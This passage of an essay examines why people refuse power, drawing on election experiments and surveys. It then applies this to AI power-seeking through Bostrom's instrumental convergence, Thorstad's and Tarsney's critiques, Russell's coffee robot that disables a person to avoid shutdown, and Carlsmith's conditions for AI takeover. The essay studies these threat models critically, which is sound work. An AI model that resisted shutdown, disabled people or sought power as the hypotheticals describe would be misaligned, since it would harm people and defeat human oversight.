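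In one round, the researchers picked the representative at random from volunteers. In another, the group elected someone to the same job. According to an early report on the project, *Women Don't Run?* (Kanthak and Woon, 2013), running cost $2 and each vote earned $1 in some versions, so a candidate needed three of the five votes to make a profit.

About 70 percent of both men and women volunteered for the random draw when it carried a cost and a reward. Harvard Kennedy School's *Women Don’t Run?*, a summary of the published experiment, gives the shares who ran in each kind of election:

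| Kind of election | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates write their own messages, running costs money | 72.5% | 50% |
| Candidates write their own messages, running is free | 78% | 60% |
| Voters see candidates' true scores, running costs money | 72.1% | 55.3% |
| Voters see candidates' true scores, running is free | 82.5% | 80% |

Women were as able as men and no less confident, so Kanthak and Woon concluded that many women dislike elections themselves, and called this *election aversion*. The gap between men's and women's willingness to run almost disappeared when campaigns were both free and truthful, but it's less clear whether truthfulness helped by itself. When running cost money, showing true scores narrowed the gap from about 22 percentage points to 17, which could easily be chance in an experiment of this size.

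In Kanthak and Woon's experiment, the elected representative only solved addition problems and had no authority over anyone, so women who avoided the election were not turning down power. In politics, someone might want power and still refuse to campaign for it. In the early report, based on 130 students, those who were good at addition were more willing to volunteer, but a woman's skill made no difference to whether she ran. Kanthak and Woon suggest that the best people for a political job may not run for it, because campaigning and governing require different abilities.

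### Money, privacy and threats

Few working-class people hold elected office. To test whether this is because they don't want to, Carnes and Lupu (2025) used ten surveys of 13,535 people in the Americas in *Are There Social Class Gaps in Nascent Political Ambition?* They found little difference in nascent ambition between social classes, but substantial differences between men and women.

This seems to conflict with Belmi and Laurin's finding that people from lower social classes were less inclined to seek power, but class may matter mostly after people become interested in running. People can consider running without being willing or able to do what it takes. Among those in the Apolitical Foundation's survey who were considering office but had not run, 45 percent said they lacked the money and 37 percent did not know how to begin.

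Lawless and Fox (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Political Ambition*, asked potential candidates in the four professions whether six common features of political life would deter them from running:

| Deterrent | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 40% |
| A negative campaign | 20% | 38% |
| Raising money | 20% | 28% |
| Less time with family | 17% | 27% |
| Dealing with the press | 12% | 26% |
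| Going door to door | 13% | 24% |

Fifty-five percent of the men and 41 percent of the women said that none of the six aspects of campaigning would deter them from running. Yet only 9 percent of men and 5 percent of women were definitely interested in running one day, so many people who could put up with a campaign still don't want the job. The list did not include overruling people or making decisions for them, so it does not show how many people dislike power itself.

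Candidates also risk threats and harassment. Pipeline Fund's *Survey of 2024 State & Local Candidates* covers 906 progressive Americans who ran for office that year. Six in ten had experienced threats or harassment, and 42 percent said harassment had made them less keen to run again. In CLOSUP's *Michigan local governments struggle to find residents willing to run for office* (2026), local leaders named potential harassment and residents' lack of time as obstacles.

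Some people who have never run for office also expect threats. Thirty percent of the potential candidates in Lawless and Fox's 2021 survey thought that local officials regularly received death threats. But about as many people had considered running as in 2001, when politics was less hostile, so fear of threats does not seem to have stopped people from considering it, though it may stop them later. In the Apolitical Foundation's survey, 17 percent of people considering office named physical violence as a barrier, rising to 25 percent in Africa and the Middle East. These figures exclude anyone who had already given up the idea out of fear.

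### What prompts people to run

Hayes and Lawless argue that people often consider running after learning about a local problem. In their 2017 survey, 27 percent of people who followed local news had considered running, compared with 16 percent of those who did not. This could mean that people interested in politics follow local news more. However, Hayes and Lawless also cite research showing that for at least several years after the *Cincinnati Post* newspaper closed in 2007, fewer people ran for local office in the places it had served.

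In one experiment with 1,000 graduates in full-time jobs, some saw four invented headlines about their own county, some saw four about national politics, and others saw none. Each headline was randomly positive or negative. The share interested in local office was 54 percent after local headlines, 49 percent after national ones and 51 percent with no headlines, and these differences could be due to chance.

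Interest in running for office rose to 63 percent among people who saw at least three negative local headlines, such as one about leaders delaying action on housing. The chance of seeing that many was 5 in 16, so this figure comes from only about 100 people if the three groups were equal in size. Interest was 59 percent among those who saw mostly negative national headlines, which is not reliably different from 63 percent. Bad news may encourage people to run whether or not it is local, perhaps because they see what they could achieve in office.

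Other people run only if someone encourages them to. In the Pipeline Fund's survey, 56 percent of candidates had not really been thinking of running until someone encouraged or recruited them. Most of them said they would not otherwise have run. The figure was 63 percent among women. In Michigan, 74 percent of local leaders thought word of mouth was an effective way to find candidates.

These candidates came from lists kept by organisations that help people run, so they may have received more encouragement than most. The survey also left out everyone who declined an invitation. When Lawless and Fox asked potential candidates to imagine encouragement from a party official, only 18 percent of men and 10 percent of women said it would definitely make them more likely to think about running. An invitation from a real person who offers to help may work better than an imaginary one, but it probably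 succeeds mostly with people who were already close to running.

### What candidates are like

The political scientist Harold Lasswell wrote in 1948 that "some personalities are power seekers". Candidates usually give other reasons. In the Pipeline Fund's survey, 65 percent said a main reason for running was to advocate for the issues they cared about most.

In *Something to Run for*, Green, Conroy and Hammond (2024) studied more than 10,000 statements people wrote to Run for Something, an organisation that helps progressive newcomers enter politics. People who wrote about a specific issue were more likely to later run for office than those who described a general interest in politics. Those who mentioned a political opportunity were more likely to run than those who wrote about their core values. This fits the rule for seeking a position, since a specific issue gives people a clear benefit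 to aim for and an open seat improves their chance of winning.

But few people would tell an organisation they hoped to impress that they enjoy being in charge. Researchers could score the statements for power imagery, as they do with picture stories, and see whether the highest scorers were more likely to run.

Cassar and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to run for office if they could share what they earned from it. They gave 320 students a task much like Kanthak and Woon's, but in one version the elected leader could give part of her earnings to the group's lowest earner. This made both men and women nearly 5 percent more willing to run. Among women, the increase came mainly from those who were less generous. Cassar and colleagues suggest that people who strongly dislike inequality may avoid a position above others even if they could share the earnings.

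Economists have other reasons to expect weak candidates. Able people can often earn more outside politics, and they can leave governing to someone else. In Sweden, these incentives do not seem to have kept able people out of politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared local and national politicians with the rest of the population, using tests that men had taken for military service. The politicians had scored higher on average for intelligence and leadership, even when the researchers allowed for family background. They also came from rich and poor families in roughly the same proportions as other Swedes.

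The men took the tests when they were young, so holding office cannot explain their scores. The tests provide no evidence about female politicians, and some Swedes who were more capable than the politicians may have stayed out of politics. Parties choose most of the candidates in Sweden, and voters mainly choose between party lists, so a capable person who hates campaigning for herself may find it easier to run there than in the United States.

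## Whether having goals is enough to make someone seek power

Most people never run for office, and many turn down promotions that would help them get what they want. Yet some philosophers who study advanced AI argue that almost any intelligent agent with goals will seek power, whether or not it enjoys having it. People fit that description, so either most of them are making a mistake or the argument leaves out something that holds them back, which might also hold back some AI systems.

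### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. His reasoning has four steps:

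1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Some things make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it.
4. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things, whatever their final goals.

Bostrom starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would settle on wise and harmless aims. Bostrom concludes that agents with very different final goals would likely pursue some of the same means, which he calls instrumental convergence.

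Survival is the simplest example. A sand counter that still exists next year can go on counting, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since it will count less sand if it stops caring about sand. Bostrom notes that people, by contrast, usually value survival for its own sake and often let their goals change. As Tarsney observes, Bostrom says little explicitly about power in his paper, but later writers made it central.

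People can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling a desire for it. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Filing saves people from trouble that would get in the way of most of their aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. In the rule for seeking a position, filing a tax return has a high *B* and a *D* of zero or less. Someone could seek power for the same kind of reason, so no amount of evidence that people don't enjoy power would refute the argument.

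### The bank one would not rob

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
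- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money.

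The step from seeking some power to seeking a catastrophic amount is even larger. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, as most people do, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks people don't try partly because they would fail and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

In the rule for seeking a position, Goal Realization means that *p* × *B* is positive. Goal Pursuit requires the whole sum to be positive, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires it to stay positive even when the cost includes the ruin of everyone else. The bank example shows that agents can decide against using a means that would be valuable to them, but only if they have scruples. A person who cared only about money would rob the bank if he were sure of escaping.

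Much therefore depends on whether engineers can give AI systems scruples. Thorstad agrees that training will sometimes produce unintended goals, but he doubts that the errors will be large enough for a system to accept human disempowerment in order to achieve something else. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It said no and gave moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do given the chance. Even people's descriptions of their own power motive are almost unrelated to the motive that researchers find in their stories.

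Researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that move between states and collect rewards. For example, suppose an agent wants to end up in its favourite state and can either shut down, which is a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with three other states. If each of the four states is equally likely to be the favourite, the chance that the agent prefers the room is 3 in 4. By this reasoning, an agent would do better under most possible goals by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown.

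Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of nine connected states that the agent can never leave. In each of them, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Nine of the 12 states are now in Dreamland, so by the same count three-quarters of agents would retire there. But a sophisticated agent would presumably regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. If so, the number of states an option contains is a poor guide to how attractive it is, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

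He also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on every possible rearrangement of them. The same is true of people. A nurse's goals come from her upbringing and work rather than from a random draw, so a survey of all possible goals would be a poor way to predict what she will do.

### When nobody can say which option brings more power

Tarsney defends a modest version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result can be either a certainty or a set of probabilities. He assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility, meaning it chooses whatever gives the best average result by its own standards. He asks what such an agent would do if its goals were random.

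The agent is more likely to choose an option that allows everything another option allows and something more. If the option expands what the agent can do in every respect, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Having more of an all-purpose resource such as money might come close to this.

Few real choices are so simple, because taking one path usually closes another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict agents' choices when nothing is known about their goals. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, for example, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

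| What the agent cares about | Chance of a good result if it rules one out | Chance of a good result if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is terrible, the other three are fine | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is excellent, the other three are worthless | 33% | 50% |

The kind of power an agent wants depends partly on how easily it is satisfied. An agent that would accept most outcomes wants to be able to block the few it dislikes, while one that would accept only a few wants to be able to bring one of them about. A nurse, for example, might have to choose between a seat on a committee that can block any ward closure and a post that lets her promote one reform. She will prefer the committee if she mainly fears closures, and the post if she mainly wants the reform. Someone who knows only that she has goals cannot tell which she will choose, or which gives her more power.

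The difficulty disappears with *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Someone who had it could block every closure and push through every reform, so it suits easy and difficult characters alike. Tarsney shows that almost absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting such power. It predicts much less in the present world. Even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, and someone who turns down a job as head of nursing is refusing far less. Seeking power is also risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life.

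Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power as such. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it, so on balance agents may still lean towards power. The two are not equally common in people. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study, more than twice as many participants paid to keep a decision about strangers' earnings as paid to avoid it.

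Also, one person's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept any other topping one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. People compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way.

### Evolution and the coffee robot

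In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not by itself create a desire for power. They think people confuse the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate each other and reproduce. They compare intelligence to a horn or a claw, which helps an animal to get what it wants but does not make it want to dominate. They attribute that desire to natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through.

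LeCun and Zador infer from other intelligent animals that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. In humans, however, testosterone is only weakly linked to dominance.

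In an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. Pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99 to 100 percent, so the robot presses it, even though it has no hatred, survival instinct or desire to dominate anyone.

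Zador answered that attacking people is dangerous because they may retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2 percent chance of a retaliation that stopped the robot, its chance of getting the coffee would fall to 98 percent, and it would not press the button. A robot too strong for retaliation to stop could protect its off switch without hurting anybody. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

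LeCun made a different objection. He said that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that only an extraordinarily stupid engineer would build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He compared the robot to a car without brakes. He also mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, since Facebook had needed to correct its own.

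LeCun added that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. If they were strong, he suggested, orangutans would try to dominate each other too. But orangutans live mostly alone, so they may have little to gain from controlling others, and they may be unable to plan years ahead. They are therefore poor evidence about an agent that could gain from power and plan how to get it.

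Russell is right that an agent can have a reason to seek power without wanting power for its own sake. His robot has a *D* of zero and still presses the button, but it does so because he gave it one goal, no fear of retaliation and no concern for the person it disables. Changing the odds, as Zador does, or the goals, as LeCun does, can reverse the robot's decision. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, concluded that the disagreement depended on whether engineers can make AI systems' values match people's. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell would not.

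### Whether intelligent people want power more

LeCun and Zador also claim in Scientific American that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They give no data, and the claim would be true even if intelligence made people much more likely to seek power. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 count as the smartest, and that 30 percent of them seek power, compared with 10 percent of the other 990. Then only three of the 102 people who seek power, or about 3 percent, are among the smartest.

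A better test is to compare the average intelligence of people who hold or want power with that of everyone else. Swedish politicians had scored above average on intelligence tests, but that may be because parties prefer clever candidates. In Kanthak and Woon's study, people who were better at adding were more willing to volunteer as representatives, but adding is a narrow skill.

By Bostrom's reasoning, more intelligent people should be quicker to see how power would help them. They should also be quicker to see its drawbacks, and they have better alternatives to give up. A gifted surgeon might be more likely than her colleagues to win a seat in parliament and still have more reason than they do to keep practising surgery. Intelligence therefore raises *p* for many positions but doesn't determine whether the whole sum is positive.

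### Six reasons to refuse

People's refusals have at least six possible explanations, which make different predictions about what would happen if power became cheap and safe.

Suppose that six people could apply to run a housing association. Each has a one-in-five chance of getting the post, and applying would cost 6 points in effort and worry. For someone who could do a lot with the post and has no feelings about power either way, it would bring 10 points. The sum is

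0.2 × 10 + 0 − 6 = −4

and she does not apply. A year later the board offers her the post outright, with a deputy to do the most tiring work. Her chance is now 1 and her cost has fallen to 1, so the sum is

1 × 10 + 0 − 1 = +9

and she accepts. Her goals and her feelings about power are the same as before.

The other five differ from her in one respect each. The first already has a secure home and income, so the post would bring him only 0.5 points. The second would lose 12 points if she got the post, because she would have to evict tenants she had promised to protect. The third has never thought of himself as someone who runs things and does not calculate what the post would bring him. The fourth belongs to a tenants' union that already wins most of what she would use the post to get, so the post would bring her only 0.5 points. The fifth dislikes overruling people so much that being in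 charge is worth −12 points to him.

| Reason for refusing | Sum when power is hard to get | Sum when it is cheap and safe | What would change the person's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor odds and high cost | −4 | +9 | Better odds and a lower cost |
| Needs already met | −5.9 | −0.5 | A threat to what he has |
| Competing values | −6.4 | −3 | A way to keep her promise |
| Never weighs the option | −4, but he doesn't work it out | +9, but he doesn't work it out | Someone suggesting it |
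| Power pooled in a group | −5.9 | −0.5 | The collapse of the union |
| Dislike of power | −6.4 | −3 | A deputy who gives the orders, or much more at stake |

Some people may not seek power because they are unlikely to get it or would have to give up too much for it. Only if this is the reason would making power easy and safe to get be enough to change their minds. If it is the reason in most cases, people abstain because of their circumstances, and a change in those circumstances would lead a great many of them to seek power.

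The man whose needs are met and the woman with the union refuse power because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits by half a point. If the remaining drawbacks disappeared, both would accept, because even a trivial benefit would then be enough. A modest person may therefore refuse every office she is likely to be offered and still accept power that comes with no drawbacks.

Indifference to power does not explain why someone refuses it. The person in the first row is indifferent, and she accepts as soon as the terms improve. Only an active dislike of power can make someone refuse a useful post that they are certain to get and that requires almost no sacrifice.

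### Evidence that separates them

The odds of winning and the costs involved affect whether people run for office, but long odds cannot explain why so many local posts in Michigan attract too few candidates.

Some people never consider running for office until somebody encourages them. They may have overlooked the option out of habit, or it may not have occurred to them because it was obviously worse than the alternatives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Someone asked by a friend for coffee does not think of taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if she did. By contrast, a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour has made a mistake by his own standards. Habit explains why someone has not run only if they agree to run once somebody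 suggests it and nothing else has changed.

If satisfied needs explain why many people don't seek power, people should lose interest in it as they become secure. They should also start to seek it again if someone threatens their freedom, as Hobbes expected. The first prediction fits the finding that autonomy, but not influence, reduces the desire for power.

People can also get the benefits of power without holding it personally. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was the combined power of many people who agree to unite it in one person or state. A citizen who can call the police, join a union or vote out a council has less reason to build up a private following. If so, people should want more power for themselves where institutions are weak, and Ralston and colleagues found that people in business valued power more in badly governed countries. But people in those countries also have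 less secure homes and incomes, so unmet needs could explain the finding instead. A better test would compare equally secure people with and without a union. If shared power replaces personal power, people who lose their union should either try to rebuild it or seek power themselves.

Some people prefer to share a decision even when making it alone would be easy. In a study by Edelson and colleagues, volunteers were more likely to leave a choice to a majority vote when the choice affected other people's winnings. Neither a low chance of success nor already having their needs met can explain this.

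In the housing example, the sums are the same whether a person has competing values or dislikes power. An employer could tell the two apart by changing the post. If the board promised not to evict anyone, the woman who had made a promise to the tenants would accept, while the man who hates overruling people would still decline. If a deputy gave all the orders instead, the man might accept, but the woman would still decline. Surveys in which power ranks last among people's values cannot distinguish the two, because a low rating may mean that people dislike power or only that they care more about other things.

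The clearest evidence that some people really dislike power comes from Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study, in which some participants paid to avoid choosing between two options they liked equally. Poor odds, satisfied needs and competing values cannot easily explain this. These participants may have disliked the responsibility more than the power, but either dislike would remain if power became easier to get. Participants who would pay neither to choose nor to avoid choosing might seek power if the offer were better.

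The best test of Bostrom's argument would be to offer people great power that required no effort or sacrifice. No researcher has done this, and history has few clear examples, because people who came close to absolute power had usually fought for it. The evidence is strongest for the kinds of power most people are offered, which are small and demand effort or sacrifice.

### What human restraint implies for AI

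One reassuring reading of this evidence is that an intelligent agent need not act on every incentive it has, since people can plan and have goals that power would serve but don't spend their lives pursuing it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defended a related view of AI in a January 2026 essay. He objected that pessimists assume an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. He did not rule out that AI systems could seek power, but he rejected the claim that they inevitably would.

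Some of his defenders explain how this could work by contrasting reasoning from consequences with what they call "shaped cognition". An AI that writes software by reasoning from consequences asks which actions would make it most likely that the software gets written, and might notice that controlling the world's computers is one of them. An AI with shaped cognition has learned to do the things that produce good code. It could understand the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, as a person can when they find no flaw in an argument. This resembles the explanation that people don't seek power out of habit, except that pointing out the option does not change the AI's decision.

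Human experts often recognise a good move without calculating it from first principles. But people also reason from consequences when they attempt something new, as engineers did to reach the Moon. Critics argue that the most useful AI systems will need the same ability, and that even if one company builds a restrained system, another can build a more powerful one without the restraint.

The second reading is that people refuse power because they are weak, roughly equal and bound to each other. Carlsmith sets out in a later essay what would have to be true for an AI system to seek power over people as a means to its goals. His conditions fall into three groups:

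- *Agency*: the system can make plans, acts on them, sticks to them and considers plans that involve seizing power.
- *Motivation*: it cares about some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- *Incentives*: seizing power is its best option overall, by its own standards.

Most adults meet the first two sets of conditions at least some of the time, for example when they plan careers, raise children or save for old age. But they usually lack the incentive to seek power. Carlsmith breaks this incentive down with the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and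 fears being caught.

Nearly all of these considerations weaken as an agent becomes stronger. If success is almost certain, the employee can ignore the fear of failure. If she has many ways to get the money, she may find one that does not offend her conscience. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI systems to seize power assumes a system in this position, able to take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such a system needs to see only a slight advantage in doing so. In a 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a machine that takes over the world to make sure it has produced at least one paperclip. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows how little downside Bostrom assumed the takeover would have for the machine.

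When a takeover is difficult, a slight advantage from having power is no longer enough to make someone seek it. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the week with his family and also to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would let him check the paperclip again and again, but it would take a month away from home, so he stays. Motivation also depends on what the person would end up with. Someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom may have no interest in it if the only way to win it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

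Human restraint is therefore limited evidence about very powerful AI systems, because researchers have observed it mainly in people who had little chance of gaining power and would have had to risk or give up a lot to try. The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues gives reason for concern, because leaders with more power over the payouts took more for themselves. But nearly half of Pikulina and Tergiman's students would not pay even a small price to set a stranger's earnings, and Thorstad would not rob the bank even if he were certain to escape. Scruples and dislikes can restrain people even when their chances of success are good, but people acquire them through upbringing and life with others. Whether an AI system has anything similar depends on how its developers train it.

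### Why a few seekers can matter more than many abstainers

Even if most agents refuse power, the few who want it may decide what happens to the rest. A village where 99 of 100 people would rather be left alone can still end up with a tyrant. The other 99 can stop him if they act together, as the followers of dominant leaders sometimes do. But their lack of ambition does not protect them if he controls the only well or the only weapons.

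The number of agents matters as well. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent agents has a 0.1 percent chance of trying to seize power. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent, although on average 999 of them would not. Among people, such attempts usually fail, because one person is seldom much stronger than his neighbours and needs allies who may refuse to help. Carlsmith accordingly distinguishes cases in which one AI system could take power alone from cases in which several would have to act. In the latter, the reluctance of a few systems might be enough to prevent a takeover.

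The calculation for independent agents may not apply to AI systems, because developers can run many copies of the same model. Carlsmith expects copies to be very similar in how well their goals match people's. If 1,000 copies always made the same choice, the chance that any of them tried to seize power would fall from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but if one did try, all 1,000 would try at once.
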